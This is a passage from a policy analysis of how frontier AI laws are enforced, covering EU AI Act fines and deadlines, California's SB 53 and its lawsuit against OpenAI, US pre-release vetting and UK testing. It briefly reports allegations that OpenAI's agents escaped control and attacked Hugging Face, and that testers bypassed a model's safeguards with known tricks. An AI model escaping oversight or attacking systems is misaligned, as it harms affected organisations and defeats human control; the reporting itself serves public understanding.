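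The May 2026 Lawfare article also gives a lower cap, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or deny access to a model. Article 101 contains no such cap. The Act's penalties for misleading national authorities use the same figures, which may explain the mistake. With a 1% cap, Larkfield would risk a fine of only €20 million for hiding evidence of a breach that could bring a €60 million fine. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is the same for hiding the evidence as for the breach, so Larkfield has less to gain by hiding it.

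Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the case in writing, and let the provider respond. If the Commission then finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. When setting a fine, it considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and whether the amount is proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the provider made in a structured dialogue or under a code of practice, so signing the Code could reduce a fine.

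A provider can challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over it. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Periodic penalty payments

Larkfield might pay €60 million and still leave the model as it is. Authorities often deal with this through periodic penalty payments, which accumulate for each day a company fails to comply. The AI Act mentions these payments in Article 101's sentence on setting amounts, and the procedural regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits for penalties. Neither gives the grounds for imposing them, the procedure or the maximum.

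Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap in the procedural regulation. He argued that the penalties are an available tool because both texts refer to them, and that one-off fines may not make a company fix a continuing problem quickly. He added that the Commission had justified its new limitation periods by the need for legal certainty, which he said applied here too.

The claim about incentives is convincing, because a company that has already paid a fine gains nothing more from fixing the problem unless it expects another penalty. The legal claim is weaker, because Article 101 opens by authorising the Commission to impose "fines", and a passing reference to periodic payments may just be a drafting error. By contrast, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which Uuk cites as models, set out the grounds for periodic payments and cap them at 5% of a company's average daily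 turnover.

CCIA Europe didn't comment on periodic payments, but its objection to interim measures applies more strongly here, because interim measures at least resemble something Article 93 allows. If the Commission had created a daily penalty and set its maximum in an implementing act, a court might well have struck it down. Amending the AI Act would be safer.

The final regulation still mentions periodic penalty payments without explaining them, so the Commission probably can't use them in practice. As a partial substitute, it can request a measure under Article 93, fine the provider for ignoring the request, and impose a larger fine for a longer infringement. But the Commission must issue preliminary findings and let the provider respond before each new fine, so the pressure on the provider builds much more slowly than it would with a daily charge. At the Digital Services Act's rate,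 that charge would be up to about €274,000 a day for Larkfield.

### California's penalties and its case against OpenAI

California's SB 53 is simpler. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own safety framework. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's rules.

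To seek a penalty under SB 53, the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone suffered harm, so the threshold is fairly low. But no one else can seek the penalty. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with its latest model release, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group could publicise its allegation but couldn't bring a case itself.

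California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older and more general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets public bodies act against a public nuisance, roughly a condition that interferes with the rights or safety of the community. SB 53 is not on the title page, but it could still play a part, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

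The older laws have some advantages for the state. It can ask for an injunction and for "abatement", an order to remove the danger, whereas the penalty clause in SB 53 provides only for money. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count many violations.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) likewise reported accusations of deceptive safety claims and dangerous development. If the state proves these allegations, it may not need to show that OpenAI broke any rule written for AI. OpenAI disputes the case, citing its technical reports, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, according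 to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*.

Private organisations can use the Unfair Competition Law too. Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are seeking court orders because private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law.

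General laws can help fill gaps in a specific AI law, but they give the authority less help in obtaining evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If a provider gave the Commission a similarly incomplete answer under Article 91, the Commission could begin proceedings to fine it for that alone.

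### Daily penalties in the Schatz–Warner bill

US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to Mills, the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The EU's rules leave daily penalties undefined. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the bill.

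| Law | What the authority must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An intentional or negligent breach, or a failure to provide information, provide access or carry out a measure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | A large developer's breach of its publication or reporting duties, or of its own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
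| California Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation |
| Schatz–Warner bill (proposed) | Non-compliance with the AI Safety Board's standards | $250,000 per violation per day |

A daily penalty gives a company a reason to fix a problem quickly. For Larkfield, the bill's figure would be close to the Digital Services Act's rate, but a flat amount has much less effect on the largest developers. A single year-long violation would cost at most about $91 million, roughly 1% of the maximum EU fine for a company of Alphabet's size.

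## Start dates, grace periods and deadlines within a case

The EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect a year after the duties they enforce. Article 113 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, applied the chapter on these models from 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, on fines. It sets no separate date for the section that lets the Commission request information, evaluate models and order measures, so that section started on the Act's general date, 2 August 2026.

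*Article 111*, as reproduced on euaiact.com, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The extra time was meant to let them adapt those models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Some of that work is slow. For example, a company that trained a model in 2023 may have to reconstruct records of its training data that no law had required it to keep.

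If Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, had released its model on 1 August 2025, the day before the cut-off, it would have had two years to comply. If it had released the model a day later, its duties would have applied at once. The difference gives providers a reason to describe a new model as an update to an old one.

It is less clear whether the Commission can investigate an older model before August 2027. The Commission can evaluate a model for systemic risk without suspecting a breach, which suggests it can. But a provider could reply that giving access is one of the obligations it has until 2027 to meet.

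| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate, order measures and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for providers of models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems built into regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

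### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The last two dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as recruitment, would have started to apply six days later.

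The Omnibus left the model rules on their original schedule. A guide on euaiact.com, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, and the model duties had been in force for almost a year. The Commission's powers over models had not yet started, but Lawfare found in May that the draft then under negotiation kept their August start date. The law also added restrictions, including a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people who have not consented. The European Commission announced that the ban starts on 2 December 2026.

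There was a reasonable case for treating the two sets of rules differently. Lawfare explains that the Commission's original proposal tied the delay to the high-risk rules to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that check products against them. Model providers already had the Code of Practice, so they had less reason to say they did not know how to comply.

The delay leaves a gap for companies that build on models. The Spanish start-up with the recruitment tool, from the first section, now has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules. If its supplier's model was new in August 2025, the supplier has had to give it technical information since then. For up to 28 months, the start-up may have little reason to check whether that information is good enough.

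### Start dates in California, New York and South Korea

California gave companies much less time. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it, and the attorney general could seek penalties from the start. The watchdog group's allegation against OpenAI came in the law's second month. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, about a year after signature, so developers there can prepare before they have any duties.

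South Korea's approach is closer to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, but the science ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The ministry chose this as a matter of policy and could presumably extend or shorten the delay. The EU wrote its grace period into the AI Act, so the Commission could not have ended it early, even after a serious incident.

California could probably move faster because SB 53 leaves less to interpret. Each large developer writes the safety framework it must then follow. The EU, by contrast, requires providers to reduce systemic risks adequately, and in August 2025 nobody could be sure what the AI Office would consider adequate.

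### A year of duties without powers

The best argument for the EU's grace period is that the guidance came late. PPC Land dates the final Code of Practice to 10 July 2025 and the Commission's guidelines to 18 July, respectively 23 and 15 days before providers' duties began. It would have been unfair to fine a company that September for misreading documents it had only just received. The Commission was not ready either, since its procedural regulation entered into force only in August 2026.

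The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), an online FAQ answer, says that during the year its AI Office received information from providers, held technical compliance dialogues with them and built the structures it needed to use its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the office's approach during the year very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he saw this approach at first hand, but his clients also benefited from it.

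Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. He thinks the requests show that the office expected companies to have used the preceding cooperative year to classify their models, prepare their documents and appoint a representative. A grace period should work roughly this way, with prompt requests once it ends.

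However, time alone did not give the AI Office enough staff, and another year of delay would have helped only if the EU had also paid for more people. When the powers began, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

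The grace period may also protect companies after it ends. The Commission can fine a provider that still had no copyright policy in September 2026, because the breach continued after the grace period. But if a provider broke a duty once, in early 2026, and then corrected the problem, the Commission would have to argue that it can punish conduct from a time when no fine was available. The Commission would probably lose, because EU courts are generally hostile to retroactive penalties.

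The main objection to a grace period is that compliance then depends on providers' goodwill. Two episodes from the EU's one-year grace period give some evidence of how far providers complied voluntarily.

### Training-data summaries

From August 2025, every provider of a new model had to publish a summary of its training content. Because these summaries are public, anyone should be able to check whether companies complied while nobody could punish them for failing to.

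The results seem to have been mixed. In early 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions of their data, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed templates. The summaries are meant to help people such as authors and photographers find out whether a developer used their work, and a broad description doesn't help them much.

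This is fairly weak evidence. The report is short and omits the names of the commercial developers and the number of inadequate summaries. Some of the models may also have had until 2027 to comply, and Digital Watch says the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had immediate obligations. A company might also sincerely believe that a short summary is "sufficiently detailed", since the phrase is open to interpretation.

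Still, the Commission could not settle that argument during the grace period because it could not bring a case. If companies gave vague public answers, they probably did no better on duties that outsiders can't check.

### Access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. EU officials spent months trying to get access.

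On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. LaCasse (2026) also reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had declined to meet members of the Parliament, citing short notice, and that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

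Anthropic agreed before then to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. But Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and the company said it would disable them for all users, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. On 1 July the Commission said the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

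The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was five months after Anthropic's announcement and 39 days after the AI Office's powers began. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, that ENISA lacked, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

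The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) sees the episode as evidence of weakness. It complains that ENISA spent weeks petitioning a private American company to let it examine a threat to the EU's own infrastructure, and argues that the AI Office should be able to evaluate such capabilities itself.

The grace period does not explain the whole delay, because the US order and the talks about security would have taken time anyway. Mythos was also not on general release, so Anthropic could have argued that it had not yet placed the model on the EU market and that the AI Act's powers did not cover it. The agency that got access, ENISA, does not enforce the Act's rules on models. The power to demand access belongs to the Commission, under Article 92. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presents ENISA's access as an early example of Article 55 being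 applied, but that article sets out providers' duties.

The episode shows how much voluntary access depends on the company. The Next Web reports that ENISA could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced Anthropic. Under Article 92, the Commission could at least have set a deadline for access and fined a provider that missed it.

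A better design would probably start different powers at different times. The law could let the authority demand information and access from the first day. At first, it could fine companies only for refusing or giving misleading answers, with fines for the harder duties starting a year later. Companies need guidance on what "adequate" risk reduction means, but they can answer a request for information without it. The authority would have to be ready sooner, with secure systems and enough staff to read the replies. The Mythos talks suggest that EU bodies still had some of this work to do in June 2026.

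### Answering preliminary findings

The shortest deadline that matters to a provider during a case is the one for answering the Commission's preliminary findings. That answer is the provider's main chance to defend itself before a fine. The draft procedural regulation would have let the Commission give providers as little as 14 days. CCIA Europe called this disproportionately tight and asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission set a minimum of 21 days in the final text.

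Suppose the Commission notifies Larkfield of its findings on Monday 7 June 2027. The next working day, Tuesday 8 June, is the first day of the period.

| Rule | Minimum time to answer | Earliest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of March 2026 | 14 days | 21 June 2027 |
| Final regulation | 21 days | 28 June 2027 |
| CCIA Europe's proposal | Four weeks | 5 July 2027 |

With two months for a complex case, Larkfield would have had until early August.

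Larkfield should file its answer a few days early, which in practice leaves it slightly less than the full 21 days. Under the regulation, a digital document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, and the Commission may ignore anything it receives late. Read literally, this means an answer that Larkfield sends on 28 June is late if the Commission acknowledges it on 29 June. The Commission has to acknowledge receipt "without delay", and a court would probably not let it benefit from its own slowness, but a careful lawyer would not rely on that.

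Larkfield also needs part of that time to read the evidence. It can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings, and the regulation does not pause the deadline while it waits for access. If another company objects to a document's disclosure, resolving the objection can take two weeks or more. Larkfield might then have a week or less to study a document central to the case.

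Larkfield could ask the Commission for an extension, provided it gives reasons and asks before the deadline expires. The Commission must consider whether the extension would harm the investigation. A provider still waiting for an important document would have strong grounds for an extension. Refusing one would also be risky for the Commission, because a court can annul a decision if the company had no proper chance to answer the case against it. But extensions are at the Commission's discretion, so Larkfield would still have to plan for 28 June.

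The answer can be at most 50 pages long. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive this limit in complex technical cases, but the final regulation doesn't include a waiver. The page limit seems a minor problem, and the three-week deadline is a much tighter constraint. Each page can have up to 4,700 characters, so 50 pages can hold nearly 40,000 words, and annexes that only supply evidence don't count toward the limit if they are proportionate. Larkfield could put its test results in an annex and use the 50 pages for argument.

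### Five years to impose a fine

The Commission has far more time than the provider. It can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct or, if the breach is continuing, up to five years after the breach ends. If Larkfield published no training-data summary until March 2029, the five years would begin then.

Almost anything the Commission does to investigate the breach restarts the five-year limitation period. The regulation's examples are information requests, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. Even with restarts, the period cannot exceed ten years. Time the case spends before the Court of Justice does not count towards either limit.

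Suppose Larkfield gives the AI Office a misleading answer on 1 March 2027. With no further action, the Commission can fine it until around 1 March 2032. If the office sends an information request about that answer on 1 February 2031, a new five-year period begins and the deadline moves to February 2036. Another request in January 2036 would start another five-year period, but the Commission would still have to impose its fine by about 1 March 2037.

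CCIA Europe asked for a closed list of actions that interrupt the period, a pause instead of a restart, and an outer limit that nothing could extend. The Commission adopted none of these changes.

The proposed pause is hard to apply because an information request is a single event, and the proposal does not say how long the pause after it should last. Stopping the clock makes more sense for a court case, which lasts for some time and has a clear end. CCIA Europe had also cited EU competition law in support of longer reply times, but that law has the same five-year period, restarts and ten-year limit.

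Its request for a closed list has more merit. In competition cases, an action interrupts the period only from the date the Commission notifies it to at least one of the companies involved. The AI regulation has no such condition, so the Commission might argue that an internal step restarted the period without the provider knowing. Requiring notification would solve this without a closed list and would take the Commission almost no effort.

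After a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Steps to enforce payment also restart that period, this time with no limit on its total length.

### Steps without a deadline

The procedural regulation sets no deadline for most of the Commission's own work. It doesn't limit how long the AI Office can take to respond to a complaint, how long an evaluation can last, or how long the Commission can take to send preliminary findings after it opens proceedings. Most importantly, it sets no deadline for the Commission to decide after the provider answers, so Larkfield could file its defence on 28 June 2027 and wait years for a result.

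The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the Commission a general duty to handle people's affairs within a reasonable time. But what is reasonable depends on the case, and a company usually finds out only by going to court afterwards. CCIA Europe asked for longer deadlines for providers but not for a deadline on the Commission's decision, perhaps because a company under investigation often benefits from delay. Delay harms users, competitors that have paid to comply, and downstream companies waiting for the fault to be fixed.

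### Timing in competition and Digital Services Act cases

Under EU competition law, companies get at least four weeks, and often about two months, to answer the Commission's formal objections. So CCIA Europe was right that its proposal matched competition practice. The Commission takes much longer to reach a decision. It opened its case about Google's Android operating system in April 2015, sent its formal objections a year later and imposed a fine in July 2018.

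The Digital Services Act is a closer comparison because the Commission was also enforcing a new law against large technology companies. Lawfare notes that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission opened the X case in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a €120 million fine in December 2025. The case took almost two years, including 17 months after the preliminary findings.

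On these figures, a short reply period saves very little time. Allowing four weeks for the defence instead of 21 days would have lengthened the X case by about 1%, and allowing two months would have lengthened it by less than 6%. The Commission spent most of the case on its own analysis and drafting.

New models make the delay more serious. Anthropic had replaced Mythos 5 with a newer version by the time ENISA's access became public, and a provider may release several more models during a two-year case. A Commission order to change a model does little good if nobody uses that model any more. A fine loses less of its effect because it punishes past conduct and can still deter the provider from using the same poor testing methods on its next model.

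The 21-day minimum applies only to cases about fines, and the Commission has quicker tools for a model that is dangerous now. It can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, or use Article 93 to tell the provider to restrict the model. It can therefore protect the public without rushing the provider's defence. CCIA Europe's four weeks would have been a reasonable minimum, particularly for smaller providers without large legal teams.

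A target for the Commission's own decision would do more to speed up cases. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition-style law for the largest online platforms, the Commission must try to decide non-compliance cases within 12 months of opening them. It took about 13 months to reach its first such decisions, against Apple and Meta, in April 2025. This was much faster than the Android or X cases, although the cases differ in complexity and the target may not be the only reason.

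A similar target could work for AI models if it were not binding. A strict deadline might lead an understaffed AI Office to avoid difficult cases or close them too early. If the office instead had a 12-month target and had to explain publicly when it missed that target, it could still take longer on a hard case, and members of the European Parliament could see whether it needed more staff.

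## Testing models before or after release

The time limits in the previous section matter only once an authority has a reason to examine a model. Lawmakers also have to decide whether the government should examine a model before the public can use it. There are three basic designs.

| Design | What happens before release | If the authority does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer applies and waits for permission | The model stays unreleased | China |
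| Notice or access without a veto | The developer informs the authority or lets it test the model | The developer releases the model as planned | The US federal framework, as written |
| Checks after release | The developer assesses its own model | The model stays on the market | The EU |

The James Madison Institute, a US think tank that opposes government vetting of models, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

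The designs differ most when the authority is slow. An understaffed approval body delays every model, including the safe ones, while an understaffed authority that checks models after release leaves dangerous ones in use. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small, so under the EU's present design the public bears most of the risk of a backlog. Developers would bear that risk under an approval system.

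### The EU's report on release day

Providers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model in the EU, though press coverage can suggest they do. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, for example, describes a power to evaluate models "before regional release". The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models but doesn't require providers to wait for the result before release. The Commission's closest equivalent to a veto is an interim measure that keeps a model off the market.

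The provider assesses its own model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider that signs the Code should do this. The provider identifies the large-scale risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that this goes far beyond what the industry was doing. But the provider also writes the criteria for what counts as acceptable, so the strength of the process depends largely on how strict it makes them.

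The AI Office sees the reasoning in a "model report", which must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. The report must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are useful because an official who reads them can often tell whether a test was too easy.

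The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the company's justification for releasing the model, but it doesn't have to include the full test results.

Suppose Larkfield signs the Code, adopts a new safety framework for its next model, and releases that model on Monday 1 March 2027. These are the latest dates the Code allows:

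| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Larkfield confirms its safety framework, two weeks before release |
| 22 February | The AI Office receives the framework |
| 1 March | Larkfield releases the model, and the AI Office receives the model report |
| 22 March | The AI Office receives the full report, if Larkfield used the extra time |

The office could therefore have a week to read about Larkfield's general methods but no time to read about the model itself. The report is more useful later, because if someone misuses the model in May, the office can compare what happened with what Larkfield predicted.

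Larkfield must also update the report when its justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. If Larkfield deliberately changes the model enough to undermine the justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. These rules matter because a model can become more dangerous after release, for instance when its developer connects it to new tools. A company that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline for sending such a report.

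### The US executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the federal government a chance to examine models earlier. Agencies must build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days.

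The 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers work with the government to choose these partners. The public may have to wait longer for the model. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in its analysis *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the government had previously considered 90 days and that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

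The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order cites none. But the order does create a government test for dangerous capabilities, which a mandatory system would need. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls such a test the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system.

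The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules in a government preview that largely left out open-source developers.

### Two models withdrawn, one held back

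On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched it three days earlier.

Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* recounts that Commerce barred "any foreign national" from accessing the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not check the nationality of so many users, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The models were available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

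The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Commerce's letter. One is a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a section of the export regulations on military-intelligence users.

Both grounds fit the case awkwardly. Export law normally concerns items that move from one country to another, but Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that such models usually stay on servers in the United States, where foreign users can access their capabilities without receiving the models themselves. A Harvard Law Review blog essay adds that in May 2025 the administration itself rescinded the rule that would have put model parameters on the list of controlled items. No court appears to have tested Commerce's theory, and there is less reason to bring a case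 now that the models are back online.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration gave what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

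### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that these steps together work like a licence, because the government now sets the standard for models, chooses who gets them early, and decides when the public gets them. He repeated the description in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October. Conner works for a progressive think tank that opposes the administration, but others have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a de facto preapproval regime on the day OpenAI limited its release.

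*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. According to the same report, however, a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

The term "licensing" fits what happened in practice better than it fits the law. Under a real licensing system, a company breaks the law by releasing a model without permission, whereas OpenAI would probably have broken no rule by launching GPT-5.6 as planned. But Commerce had just shut down a competitor's models without publishing any test that they had failed, so refusing would have been a large risk for OpenAI. The evidence is only two episodes in one month, and it is hard to say how the government would treat a developer it had no existing quarrel with.

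In early November the administration declined to release key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US could ask a developer to withhold a model that the AI Office has a legal right to examine.

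### Testing by agreement in the UK

The UK AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It is part of the government but is not a regulator, so it can't demand access to a model or delay a release. It reports what it finds to the developer, which decides what to do.

In 2024 the institute and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later.

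Companies may be more open with testers who can't block a product, and a developer can fix problems before customers find them. But this kind of testing depends on the developer being willing to take part, and the public may learn about a weakness only after the model is in use.

Voluntary testing also depends on trust in the testers. The US counterpart, now called CAISSI, has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the government had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. A developer in a dispute with the administration might reasonably hesitate to give CAISSI an unreleased model.

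### Harm that a later check would miss

The best argument for testing before release is that some harm can't be undone. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, withdrawing the model a week later does not help the people already infected. Testing before release also gives the authority more leverage, because a developer that wants to start earning money has a strong incentive to answer questions quickly. After launch, thousands of customers may depend on the model, and restricting it would hurt them too.

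This doesn't justify testing every model in advance. Let *L* be the harm that a dangerous model would cause before a later check could stop it. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and *D* the cost of the delay. Ignoring false alarms, waiting is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *D*

Suppose a 30-day wait costs €60 million, one model in 50 is dangerous, and the test catches half of the dangerous ones. Waiting is then worthwhile only if *L* exceeds €6 billion. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, *L* covers only the harm done before someone notices the problem and the developer switches off access. This will often be well below €6 billion, except for very fast and severe harms. For an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, *L* also includes the harm people do with their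 copies for years afterwards. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the parameters.

### Delay, false alarms and political discretion

A 30-day wait does more harm in AI than in most industries because models go out of date quickly. If a company's model leads the market for four months, a month's wait takes up a quarter of that time. RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, warns that US restrictions could shift sales to Chinese competitors. Customers do have alternatives. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably came before June, so it is poor evidence that vetting drives customers away.

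False alarms are harder to assess. Every user of Fable 5 lost access for 19 days, and the government has not published evidence to show whether the danger justified this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a view that officials were continuing a feud with Anthropic and were not seriously frightened by the model. That is speculation, but without published criteria the government can't easily disprove it.

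Officials who can demand safeguards can also use that power to demand favours. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could extract concessions from developers whose revenue depends on its approval, including limits on what a model may say. Conner imagines a government that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the other.

These objections are serious, but they apply mainly when an authority uses its discretion in secret, and they would apply just as much if it secretly decided which models to withdraw after release. A government may have good reason to classify its hacking tests, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. It has much less reason to hide which models it reviews, how long a review takes and who decides. Conner himself accepts that Congress may need to let the executive restrict models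 temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

### An open-weight release

Suppose an invented company, Fenwright, plans to publish the parameters of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Approval before release works best for open-weight models, because no one can prevent the harm after release. The authority can later reverse a mistaken refusal, but not a mistaken approval. It would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, since people who download the model can remove them. However, requiring approval would not stop a foreign company from posting a similar model online, and the requirement might not survive in a US court. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating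 open-weight models.

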